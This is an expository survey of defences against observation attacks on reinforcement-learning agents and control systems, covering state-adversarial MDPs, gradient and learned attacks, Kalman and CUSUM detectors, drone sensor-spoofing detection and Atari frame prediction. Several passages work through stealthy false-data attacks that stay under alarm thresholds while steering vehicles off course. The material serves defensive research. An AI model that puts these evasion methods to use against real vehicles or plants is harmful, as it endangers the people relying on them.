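# Dynamics models as a defence against observation attacks in reinforcement learning and control

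## Observation attacks and the uses of a dynamics model

An observation attack alters a control policy's input without changing the environment. For example, an attacker might give a car a false GPS position or add faint noise to its camera image, causing the car to steer by the false input. Neural network policies are especially vulnerable because an alteration too small for a person to notice can change which action the network chooses.

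Some defences against observation attacks use a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state or observation from earlier ones and the actions taken. The function can be given by physics or learned from data. For example, a cart at one metre, rolling at half a metre per second, will not be at three metres a tenth of a second later, so a sensor reading that puts it there must be wrong. A defender can use the model to check a reading, correct it, or work out how much damage a false one could do.

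### Acting on a false observation

Much of the work comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to act in an environment. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in state s and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). A policy π maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the average return a policy earns from s onward, and Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in s and then follows the policy. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns Q with a neural network and picks the action with the highest value. Other methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train a policy network directly.

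Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the attack a formal model that most later work uses, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the setting just described, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. The adversarial version adds a set B(s), which holds the observations an attacker may substitute when the true state is s. Usually B(s) contains everything within a distance ε of s. That distance is the attacker's budget, most often the largest allowed change to any one coordinate or pixel. The attacker picks a perturbed observation from B(s), the agent acts on it, and the environment moves on from the true state s. For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest attacker satisfies

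$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big]$$

The false state ŝ enters in one place only, inside the policy. Rewards and transitions depend on s.

Zhang and colleagues show how much an observation attack can matter, using a toy environment with three states and two actions. Without an attacker, the best policy collects a reward of 1 at every step, which gives it a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. An attacker who can display any state in place of any other shows the second state when the environment is in the first, and the first when it is in the second or third. The agent then takes the unrewarded action every time, and its value falls to 0. A policy that chooses actions by coin flip has a value of 50 with or without the attacker, because its actions don't depend on what it observes. The example also proves that,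 under attack, there is not always a policy that is best from every starting state among those that use only the current observation.

Unlike a misled image classifier, whose error affects only one label, a misled agent takes a wrong action that puts the environment in a worse true state, from which the attack continues. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two routes home, one of which runs close to a bomb. Both routes earn the same reward without an attack. On the dangerous route, a very small deviation ends the episode, so even a policy whose actions barely change under attack can lose everything.

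Zhang and colleagues bound the loss in value by a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that the attacker can cause at any state. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest reward. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the constant is about 19,800, while the return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only when the attacker shifts the probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

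### The attacker's problem and the standard attacks

Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is also a Markov decision process. Its states are the true states, its actions are the perturbed observations in B(s), and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train an attacker, and at least one optimal attacker is deterministic. The attacker also has better information than the agent, because it sees the true state. Training is difficult when observations are images, because each action is then an entire image and the action space is very large.

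Attacks that need less computation treat each time step separately. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how a chosen loss changes with each input value and takes a single gradient step (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the allowed set after each. MinBest looks for the observation that makes the agent least likely to choose the action it would prefer in the true state. Maximal action difference (MAD, or MaxDiff) looks for the observation that changes the agent's whole distribution over actions the most.

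*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, a learned attacker with two parts. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the policy at each state, and an "actor" computes the perturbation that pushes it furthest that way. The director chooses among actions or directions in action space, a far smaller set than all possible images. Unlike the step-by-step attacks, PA-AD plans ahead and can steer an agent into a trap several moves away, but it needs access to the victim's network.

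A weak attack can make a vulnerable agent look robust. On the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Sun and colleagues gave each attack a budget of 0.0002 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of one grey level. A plain DQN still scored 21 under random noise of that size, but it scored 15 under MaxDiff, −10 under MinBest and −21 under PA-AD. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, an agent trained for robustness scored 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under MaxDiff, but −1,296 under PA-AD with the same budget as MaxDiff.

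However, an agent can do badly under even a simple attack if its policy is brittle. In CartPole, a standard task, a cart balances a pole for up to 500 steps. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that plain agents fell from 500 steps to about 300 when an attacker could shift each sensor value by up to 0.05. Random noise within the same limits reduced them to about 291 steps.

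### Defences without a dynamics model

Mixing attacked observations into training is a poor defence. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a PPO agent attacked during half its training steps earned a reward of 174 with no attacker present, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent.

Smoothing the policy works better. SA-DQN and SA-PPO, from the same paper, add a penalty to the training loss whenever a perturbation within the budget could change the agent's preferred action or shift its action distribution. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which computes upper and lower bounds on the network's output over all allowed inputs. Its DQN form penalises overlap between the output ranges of a good action and a much worse one. WocaR, from Liang and colleagues, trains an extra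 network to estimate the return under the worst attack. It trains the policy to favour actions that keep that estimate high, and smooths it most in states where a wrong action does the most harm.

Liang and colleagues compared the DQN versions at a budget of 3/255, or three grey levels. Their average scores on the Atari game BankHeist were:

| Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
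| DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,045 | 754 |

Another approach alternates between training the agent and training an attacker against it. ATLA uses a general reinforcement learning attacker, and PA-ATLA uses PA-AD. On Ant, PA-ATLA scored 2,986 under PA-AD, while the smoothed agent scored below zero. Liang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker as well doubles the computation and the number of samples.

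The smoothed agents fail when the attack budget grows. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) tested SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN on Pong under PGD. Both agents kept the full 21 points at budgets of 1/255 and 3/255 but dropped to about −21 at 15/255. On Freeway, WocaR scored higher under the PA-AD attack at 15/255 (21.6) than at 3/255 (12.3), but only because its policy had degenerated into moving forward whatever the screen showed.

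Sun and Zheng give two reasons for the collapse. The computed limits on the network's output become loose over a large set of inputs, and the network cannot generalise well enough to choose one action for the whole set. A more basic problem is that the same reading can come from states that need different actions. Suppose a cart runs on a track with a wall at 2 metres, and an attacker can falsify its position reading by half a metre. A reading of 1.5 may then mean 1.0, where the cart should keep going, or 2.0, where it has already hit the wall. No function of that single reading is right in both cases, however smooth it is. Earlier readings and the forces the motor has applied can be used to distinguish the two cases, but smoothing does not use them.

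A budget also describes only one kind of change. According to *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), agents with standard training can withstand changes in brightness, contrast and rotation better than SA-DDQN (a close relative of SA-DQN) and RADIAL agents.

### Four uses of a dynamics model

In the same cart example, the attacker's budget is now reduced to 0.10 metres. The speed sensor is accurate and reads 0.50 metres per second. Each time step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the model adds 0.05 metres to the position at each step. The position sensor reads 1.00 metres at one step and 1.15 metres at the next.

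The defender can detect the attack by comparing the observation with the model's prediction. From the reading of 1.00 metres, the model predicts 1.05, but the observed position is 1.15. The difference of 0.10 is the prediction error, which control theory calls the residual or innovation. If ordinary sensor noise stays below 0.03 metres, an error this large raises an alarm. The alarm does not show where the cart actually is, so the system still needs some response, such as braking.

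It can also replace the reading, giving the policy 1.05 instead of 1.15, which is called denoising or purification. The policy needs no retraining, but its input is only as accurate as the estimate, and an estimate built on earlier estimates can drift. Sun and Zheng purify Atari frames with a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy images into clean ones. Their model learned from unattacked play which frames occur, not how one frame follows another.

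A more cautious defender assumes that the first reading may also have been false, and uses both readings to narrow down the true state. A first reading of 1.00 with a budget of 0.10 puts the cart between 0.90 and 1.10, so one step later it must be between 0.95 and 1.15. The second reading puts it between 1.05 and 1.25. The cart must therefore be between 1.05 and 1.15, half the range given by the second reading alone. These positions form the belief set, the set of states still possible given the observations, actions, dynamics and budget. The agent can then choose the action with the best worst-case outcome over this set.

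Finally, the defender can certify the policy before the cart runs. Starting with every position the cart could occupy, the defender works out every reading the attacker could substitute, every force the policy might apply in response and every position that could follow, then repeats this to the end of the episode. If none of the ranges of positions reaches the wall, no attacker within the budget can cause a crash. The lowest total reward possible within these ranges is a lower bound on the return. The ranges tend to widen at each step, and if they become too wide, the guarantee is no longer useful.

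Detection and replacement can work with a dynamics model that is right on average, but a belief set can exclude the true state after a single transition that the model wrongly treats as impossible. A certificate fails in the same way unless it includes an allowance for the model's error.

### What a test or a proof establishes

A static attacker ignores the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A static attacker who adds 0.10 metres to the cart's reading in one step sets off the alarm. An adaptive attacker adds 0.02 metres per step. Because each prediction starts from the previous false reading, each error stays under the threshold, and after five steps the reading is wrong by the full 0.10 metres. The natural way to attack any defence that checks for consistency is to make the false observations follow plausibly from earlier ones. Results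 against static attackers deserve little trust in any case. Oikarinen and colleagues note that stronger attacks broke all 13 published image-classifier defences examined in one study.

Attackers can adapt to a defence to different degrees. Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers against an agent that tracks a belief set on a five-by-five grid. The agent's average return was −159 against attackers that saw only the true position, and −435 against attackers that also saw the belief set. Both groups had trained against the same defence, so testing it against the first group alone would have made it look far stronger than it was.

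Any such test measures empirical robustness, which is performance against particular attacks. A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that no attacker within the budget can do more damage than some bound. Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of SA-DQN, one with computed limits on the network's output and one against PGD itself. Both scored a perfect 21 on Pong under PGD at 1/255. For the first version, they could prove that no perturbation within the budget would change any action in the games played, but they could not prove this for any of the second version's actions. On RoadRunner, they could prove it for 47.5% of the first version's actions. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" for training methods of this kind, because the training gives no certificate for unchecked inputs.

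Most of these proofs concern one decision at a time. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an attacker falsifies the position of a moving obstacle, and the agent picks the action whose value has the highest guaranteed lower bound across the obstacle's possible true positions. Liang and colleagues object that an action with a good bound now may still lead to states where the next attack does great harm. Guaranteeing the return requires tracking the consequences of actions through the episode, which Zhang and colleagues thought impossible for most tasks because the dynamics are too complex. A learned model can make the dynamics tractable enough to try. Another method, policy smoothing, certifies the expected return of a policy that acts on deliberately randomised observations, but *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes a trade-off in which the return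 that can be guaranteed falls as the certificate covers larger perturbations.

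## Linear models in control: checking a sensor against its predicted reading

According to *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012), engineers traditionally compared sensor readings with a model's predictions to find broken equipment. Attacks are harder to detect than faults because an attacker can choose false readings close to the predictions.

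### The model, the filter and the alarm

The usual model is a linear state-space model:

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t)+w(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t)+v(t)+a(t)$$

Here x is the true state, u the control input and y the sensor readings. A describes how the state changes by itself, B how the controls affect it, and C how the sensor readings depend on it. Random disturbances w and sensor noise v are usually Gaussian. The attacker's contribution, a(t), appears only in the second equation, so it can change the true state only by misleading the controller.

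Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, give the example of a vehicle with time steps of 0.1 seconds. Its state is its position and velocity, and its control input is its acceleration:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of A adds a tenth of the velocity to the position, and B adds a tenth of the acceleration to the velocity. C has a single row because the vehicle has only a position sensor.

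The Kalman filter estimates the state in two steps. It first predicts the new state from the last estimate x̂ and the last control input. When the reading arrives, it corrects the prediction by a fraction of the prediction error, or innovation, z:

$$\hat x^-(t)=A\hat x(t-1)+Bu(t-1),\qquad z(t)=y(t)-C\hat x^-(t),\qquad \hat x(t)=\hat x^-(t)+Kz(t)$$

The gain K is low when the sensors are noisy, which keeps the estimate close to the prediction, and high when disturbances are large. The filter supplies both an estimate to use in place of the raw reading and an innovation that an alarm can test.

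The chi-squared alarm tests one time step at a time. It computes g = zᵀΣ⁻¹z, where z is the innovation and Σ is its covariance when there is no attack. If the model is right, g then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per sensor, so the engineer can look up the alarm level for any false-alarm rate. With one sensor, a level of 6.63 gives false alarms on 1% of readings. At ten readings a second, that is one false alarm every ten seconds on average, so a practical level has to be much higher.

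The cumulative-sum alarm (CUSUM) adds up small discrepancies over time:

$$S(t+1)=\max\big(0,\;S(t)+|z(t)|-b\big)$$

It goes off when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance b stops ordinary noise from accumulating.

### A slow drift

Suppose a vehicle on a line obeys x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), without noise. The filter has a gain of 0.5 and starts with an exact estimate. An alarm goes off if the innovation exceeds 0.3 in either direction.

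Let e(t) = x̂(t) − x(t) be the error in the estimate. The prediction step adds the same u to the estimate as the vehicle adds to its position, so the error stays the same until the correction. Therefore

$$z(t)=a(t)-e(t-1),\qquad e(t)=e(t-1)+0.5\,z(t)$$

If the attacker suddenly adds 1.0 to the first reading, the innovation is 1.0 and the alarm goes off.

Now suppose the attacker adds 0.1 to the first reading, 0.2 to the second, 0.3 to the third and so on, so that a(t) = 0.1t. The first innovation is 0.1. Each correction then closes half the gap between estimate and reading, and the attacker widens the gap by another 0.1:

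$$z(t+1)=0.5\,z(t)+0.1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad z(t)=0.2\,(1-0.5^t)$$

The innovations run 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, and never exceed 0.2. The error equals the offset minus half the innovation:

$$e(t)=0.1t-0.1\,(1-0.5^t)$$

After 100 steps this is 10 − 0.1, or 9.9. A controller that tries to hold the vehicle at zero will have moved it to about −9.9, while its estimated position is still close to zero.

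A CUSUM alarm with b = 0.15 and τ = 0.3 catches this drift at the ninth reading, when the error is about 0.8. But Quinonez and colleagues derive the strongest attack that such an alarm misses, in which the attacker chooses each false reading to keep S exactly at τ. In the example, the innovation is 0.45 at the first step and 0.15 at every later step, which causes an error of about 7.7 after 100 steps. This is about half the error of 15 that an attacker can cause against the simple alarm by holding the innovation at 0.3.

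An attacker can also exploit noise. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes an attack that reverses the sign of every innovation. Without an attack, positive and negative innovations are equally likely, so the reversed innovations have the same distribution and the chi-squared alarm goes off no more often than usual. But every correction now moves the estimate in the wrong direction. Among attacks that transform the innovation linearly, this one causes the largest estimation error.

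### When the error can grow without limit

How large an error an undetected attack can cause depends on the plant. If the vehicle's equation becomes x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t) for some number A, the error is e(t) = Ae(t−1) + 0.5z(t). Suppose the attacker again holds the innovation at 0.3. With A = 0.9, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds 1.5. With A = 1, it grows by 0.15 a step. With A = 1.1, the plant amplifies old errors, and the total error exceeds 20,000 after 100 steps.

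Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to destabilise a plant with many state variables without setting off the alarm. They assume a linear plant with Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter, a standard optimal controller and an attacker who controls some of the sensors. The attack is possible when:

- A has an eigenvector v whose eigenvalue is at least 1 in size, so that a deviation along v does not die out by itself;
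- the attacker controls every sensor that measures a deviation along v (Cv is zero in the entries of all the honest sensors);
- the false readings can push the estimation error in the direction of v.

If no eigenvector meets all three conditions, any undetected attack causes only a bounded error. Mo notes on the paper's web page that the printed proof of the second theorem is wrong but the theorem itself is correct, and links to a new proof sketch.

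The condition shows which extra sensors would help. The vehicle model with position and velocity as its states has an eigenvalue of 1, and a shift in position alone is a corresponding eigenvector. Adding an uncompromised position sensor prevents the attack, because that sensor's innovation grows with the position error. An uncompromised speed sensor does not prevent it, because the vehicle can be 10 metres from its estimated position and still be moving at the estimated speed.

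*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) considers an attacker who knows the filter and alarm settings exactly and never triggers the chi-squared alarm. Such an attacker can still destabilise the estimate if A has an eigenvalue with magnitude greater than 1.

Defenders can also protect the data in transit. A message authentication code, a cryptographic tag on each reading, exposes any change made on the network, but tagging every message uses computing time and bandwidth. In *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication*, Khazraei and Pajic (2020) show that occasional tags can be enough. They prove that, with a suitable detector, authenticating some sensors once in every bounded interval keeps the error bounded, because even an attacker who knows the schedule has to bring the error back down before each authenticated reading.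 In the drift example, an authenticated reading at the tenth step would produce an innovation of −0.8 and set off the alarm. The tags don't help against an attacker who deceives the sensor itself, for example with a false GPS signal.

Another defence hides the model from the attacker. *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (2016) varies the system's dynamics over time so that the attacker cannot compute fake sensor readings that match them. It reports that this prevents unbounded errors.

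### Recovering the state when only some sensors are false

Fawzi and colleagues consider a different attacker, one with no budget on the size of a change. A corrupted sensor may report any number at all, but the attacker controls at most q of the p sensors, and always the same ones. The defender knows A and C exactly but not which sensors are false, and the basic theorem assumes no noise. The defender can recover the true state from T time steps of readings if and only if, for every nonzero vector d,

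$$\big|\operatorname{supp}(Cd)\cup\operatorname{supp}(CAd)\cup\dots\cup\operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}d)\big|>2q$$

The vector d is the difference between two possible initial states, and supp picks out the sensors whose readings differ between them. The condition therefore requires any two initial states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point in the T steps. For example, suppose two sensors measure the same position, one reads 0 and the other reads 1, and at most one sensor can be false. The data don't show which reading is false. If a third sensor also measures the position, the two that agree must be right.

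Therefore, q must always be less than p/2. For almost all pairs A and C (all but a set of measure zero), the defender can tolerate any q below this limit, given as many time steps as the state has variables.

The dynamics can let a defender recover the state when a single set of readings is not enough. In an example adapted from Fawzi and colleagues, the state is five numbers that each move one place round a ring at every step, with one sensor at each place. From one set of readings, the defender cannot correct a false sensor, because no other sensor measures the number at its place. After five steps, every number has passed every sensor, and the defender can correct two false sensors.

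The defender recovers the state by looking for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain all the readings. This search is NP-hard in general, so Fawzi and colleagues replace it with a convex problem that can be solved efficiently but sometimes tolerates fewer corrupted sensors. They tested this method on a simulated power network with 10 state variables and 35 sensors, running 200 simulations for each number of corrupted sensors. It recovered the state every time with up to four corrupted sensors, and in more than 90% of simulations with up to twelve.

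These results depend on the favourable assumption that the attacker cannot corrupt the sensor measuring a generator's rotor angle. Fawzi and colleagues made this assumption because the other 34 sensors cannot determine the state without it. By their theorem, recovery of the state in a network like this is not guaranteed if the attacker can corrupt even one sensor of its choice. The result for "almost all" systems would have suggested that recovery was possible with up to seventeen false sensors, but real plants can be exceptions because of their structure.

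The theorem does not cover the attacks common in reinforcement learning, which change every coordinate slightly and so leave no sensor uncorrupted. These attacks act more like sensor noise. Khazraei and Pajic cite a result for bounded noise in which the worst-case error of this type of estimator is proportional to the size of the noise, as long as few enough sensors carry larger false signals. They also show that if the attacker can corrupt any number of sensors, the error can grow without limit even on some stable plants, where a Kalman filter would keep it bounded.

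### Models fitted to drones and cars

An attacker can interfere with a vehicle's sensors without hacking. Quinonez and colleagues mention false GPS signals that affected more than 24 ships in the Black Sea, and sound waves that disturb a drone's gyroscope.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, fitted linear state-space models to 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, covering four real vehicles and several simulated ones, including drones and ground rovers. For one drone, the model takes the roll angle that the navigation software requests and predicts the angle that the drone reaches, using three internal state variables. The model is deterministic and describes the vehicle and its controller together. The researchers used a standard program to fit its coefficients to recorded flights, and about five flights were enough.

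The detector averages the squared difference between the measured and predicted angles over a time window, which lasts 2.6 seconds for this drone. The largest average in normal flights sets the alarm level. Within a window, the model runs on its own predictions, so false readings during that time cannot affect its predictions. At the end of the window, the model restarts from the measured state, including any false offset that has built up.

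Choi and colleagues flew 20 new missions with each set-up without a false alarm. In another 20 missions with each set-up, the detector detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. It took 0.1 seconds to detect false gyroscope data on a real drone and 0.6 seconds for false GPS data on a real rover. In all these tests, added software, rather than equipment outside the vehicle, altered the signals.

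However, Choi and colleagues assume a weak attacker, who does not know at least one of three things: the vehicle's physical properties, its controller settings or its current commands. Many of the test attacks were also crude. In a test of different attack sizes, the mildest random attack on the roll angle used values between −36 and 36 degrees. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a false signal that closely follows the vehicle's dynamics could escape detection, though they expect it to be hard to produce.

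Quinonez and colleagues built SAVIOR, which uses a more accurate model, and tested it against a stronger attacker. Its drone model consists of 12 nonlinear equations of motion from standard physics. Only constants such as the drone's mass and rotor thrust are unknown, and a fitting program chooses them to minimise the squared difference between predicted and recorded sensor values. An extended Kalman filter, which approximates the nonlinear equations with linear ones at each step, makes the predictions, and a CUSUM alarm checks the sensor readings against them.

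On a drone whose gyroscope readings were shifted by constant offsets, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%. At a similar detection rate, a detector modelled on that of Choi and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of about 40%. This falls short of the perfect record in the earlier study, probably because a small constant offset is harder to distinguish from ordinary model error than a wildly changing angle. SAVIOR detected a false GPS signal after 0.2 seconds.

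Quinonez and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew each detector fully and kept the false readings just below its alarm level. During a 20-second attack on the altitude reading, the drone with the linear detector crashed without an alarm. The drone with SAVIOR drifted from its altitude but returned to it when the attack ended. SAVIOR also failed to detect the attack, but its more accurate predictions allowed a lower alarm level, which limited the attacker to smaller changes in the readings.

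The lower alarm level makes false alarms more likely in bad weather. A simulated gust caused false alarms in SAVIOR because its equations don't include wind. Adding a simulated wind sensor and a wind term to the model removed them. Choi and colleagues, who used a looser alarm, found only small errors in winds of up to 25 metres per second, but a large error at 30.

In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) went on from detecting attacks to recovering from them. They report that their software prevented crashes during attacks on several sensors.

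### Replacing the equations with a neural network

Quinonez and colleagues argue against using a neural network to model the vehicle. A network may learn motions that no real drone can make, and its alarms give little indication of what went wrong. A fitted physical model also needs less data, since the form of the equations is already known.

The argument is weaker for cameras, because nobody can write down an equation for every pixel. SAVIOR avoids the problem on its test car, which follows a line on the floor. An image-processing program reduces each camera frame to the car's distance from the line, and the model predicts only that distance. When Quinonez and colleagues shifted the distance by half a metre, the alarm went off after 0.1 seconds. A policy that acts on whole images needs a model that predicts images or a learned summary of them. Recent work also uses neural world models to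 reject faulty sensors.

A neural dynamics model can cover many more environments than a linear one, but the guarantees for linear systems do not carry over to it. The chi-squared alarm level relies on Gaussian innovations with a known covariance, so a defender with a neural model has to set the level from recorded data. Mo and Sinopoli's condition uses the eigenvectors of A, and the limit on corrupted sensors uses both A and C, but a neural network has no such fixed matrices. Its prediction error can also rise without an attack, because the agent has reached a situation missing from the training data.

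## Predicting the next frame in Atari games

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, applied the predict-and-compare method to policies that act on whole images. They trained a neural network to predict each screen of an Atari game from earlier screens and actions. If the policy would act differently on the predicted screen than on the observed one, the defence reports an attack and gives the policy the predicted screen instead. The defence can be trained without examples of attacks.

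### The frame predictor

The network's design comes from *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games* (Oh, Guo and colleagues, 2015). It has three parts. The network is deterministic, so it predicts a single frame and gives no estimate of uncertainty.

The encoder is a convolutional network that compresses the last few frames into a list of features h, which has 2,048 entries in the original design. It needs several frames because one frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

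The second part combines the features with the action a, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the chosen action:

$$h'_i=\sum_{j,l}W_{ijl}\,h_j\,a_l+b_i$$

Because a has only one nonzero entry, this amounts to a separate weight matrix for each action. The effect of moving a paddle up can therefore depend on what is on the screen, whereas adding a fixed list of numbers for each action would change the features by the same amount regardless of the screen. With 18 actions, the full array W would have about 75 million weights. Oh and colleagues replace it with three smaller matrices that the actions partly share, reducing the total to about 8 million.

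The decoder turns the new features h′ back into pixels.

To collect training data, Lin and colleagues had trained DQN agents play each game while choosing a random action 30% of the time. This gave one million frames per game. The training loss is the squared difference between predicted and real pixels, averaged over K steps:

$$L_K=\frac{1}{2K}\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\hat o_{t+k}-o_{t+k}\big\|^2$$

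Here o is a real frame and ô is a predicted one. Training starts with K = 1, then moves to 3 and finally 5. When K is 3 or 5, the network takes its own predictions as input for the later steps, so the loss penalises small errors that grow over time. Oh and colleagues found that training was unstable without this gradual increase.

Squared error gives little weight to small objects. Oh and colleagues report that their networks had trouble predicting bullets in Space Invaders, which cover only a few pixels. The networks also could not predict which side new objects would enter from in Seaquest, because the game chooses the side at random. Even so, a DQN that received only predicted frames scored almost as well as usual, as long as the predictor restarted from real frames every few steps. Visual foresight needs to predict only one step ahead.

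### Comparing actions

At each step, the defender runs the policy π twice, once on the observed frame and once on the predicted frame. It then adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities, which gives the l1 distance:

$$D=\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid\hat o_t)-\pi(a\mid o_t)\big|$$

If D exceeds a threshold, the defender treats the observed frame as false, and the agent acts on the predicted frame.

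Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on the predicted frame. It might give them 0.86, 0.08 and 0.06 on a clean observed frame, so D is 0.08. An attack that makes the second action the most probable might change the probabilities to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, which raises D to 1.70.

Comparing pixels would separate the two cases less clearly. Lin and colleagues tested attacks with a budget of 0.003, which is less than one grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1. If the predictor draws the ball one pixel away from its true position, a few pixels are wrong by far more than that. An alarm that tolerates such pixel errors could easily miss the attack. The perturbation has a large effect on the policy's output, however, because the attacker chose it for that purpose.

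The action test misses perturbations that leave the action probabilities almost unchanged. These perturbations do little harm at that step, but the altered frame still becomes part of the predictor's next input. False alarms are likely when two actions are almost equally good, because a small prediction error can then change which action the policy selects.

### Results against a static attacker

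Lin and colleagues tested the defence on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, ChopperCommand and MsPacman, with three separately trained DQN agents for each game. The attacker had full access to the policy network but did not know about the defence. The attacks were FGSM; the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step several times; and an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner.

In the detection tests, the attacker altered each frame with probability one half. Lin and colleagues counted an attack only if it changed the agent's action, because they thought including failed attempts could make the detector look unreasonably good. This rule also favours a detector that compares actions, since it excludes the perturbations such a detector is most likely to miss.

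They compared visual foresight with three detectors designed for image classifiers:

- Feature squeezing filters the image and uses the filtered copy to look for signs of an attack.
- An autoencoder has the same architecture as the frame predictor, but without the action step.
- The dropout detector runs the policy 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

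Visual foresight compared favourably with these detectors on precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks detected) in all five games. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of scores. In another test, the attacker altered 200 frames in a row, paused, and then repeated the attack. The distance D closely followed the periods of attack, even though the predictor received attacked frames as input during those periods.

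Lin and colleagues also measured the return as the share of attacked steps rose from none to all. Agents that switched to the predicted frame kept performing well even when a large portion of the steps were attacked, but agents that took a random action after each alarm did not. The benefit therefore came from the predicted frame as well as the alarm.

Detection depends heavily on how accurate the predictions are. For Pong, Lin and colleagues saved copies of the predictor at six stages of training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, and used each in the detector. Copies with lower pixel error detected attacks better. The method therefore suits games and controlled settings such as indoor robotics. Lin and colleagues think it is hard to extend to the open world, where appearances vary widely and the next frame is uncertain.

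### When the perturbation also affects the predictor

The defence relies on the assumption that a perturbation made to fool the policy has little effect on the predictor. The test with 200 attacked frames supports this for the attacks that Lin and colleagues used, which compute a new perturbation for every frame.

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt visual foresight and tested it against universal perturbations, which the attacker computes once and adds to many frames. UAP-S and UAP-O use a recorded game to find a small pattern that changes the agent's action in most situations. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in the policy's input, while UAP-O uses the same one for all four. OSFW computes its pattern from the first part of each game and applies it to the rest. OSFW(U) computes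 one pattern in advance and reuses it in every game. All four attacks use the policy network but do not account for the defence, so these attackers are static too.

The agents with visual foresight had these average scores over ten games:

| Game and budget | No attack | FGSM | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −19.7 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.02 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −19.7 | −20.5 |
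| Pong, 0.05 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −20.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 0.01 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 24.1 | 20.9 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Freeway, 0.05 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Without a defence, every attack at a budget of 0.01 reduced the Pong score to −19.8 or lower and the Freeway score from 34 to 4 or lower. Visual foresight therefore gave complete protection against FGSM and partial protection against UAP-S. In Pong, it gave almost none against OSFW and OSFW(U). Tekgul and colleagues describe the defence as effective against UAP-S, but at a budget of 0.01 the defended agent only roughly tied with an opponent it normally beats by 21 points.

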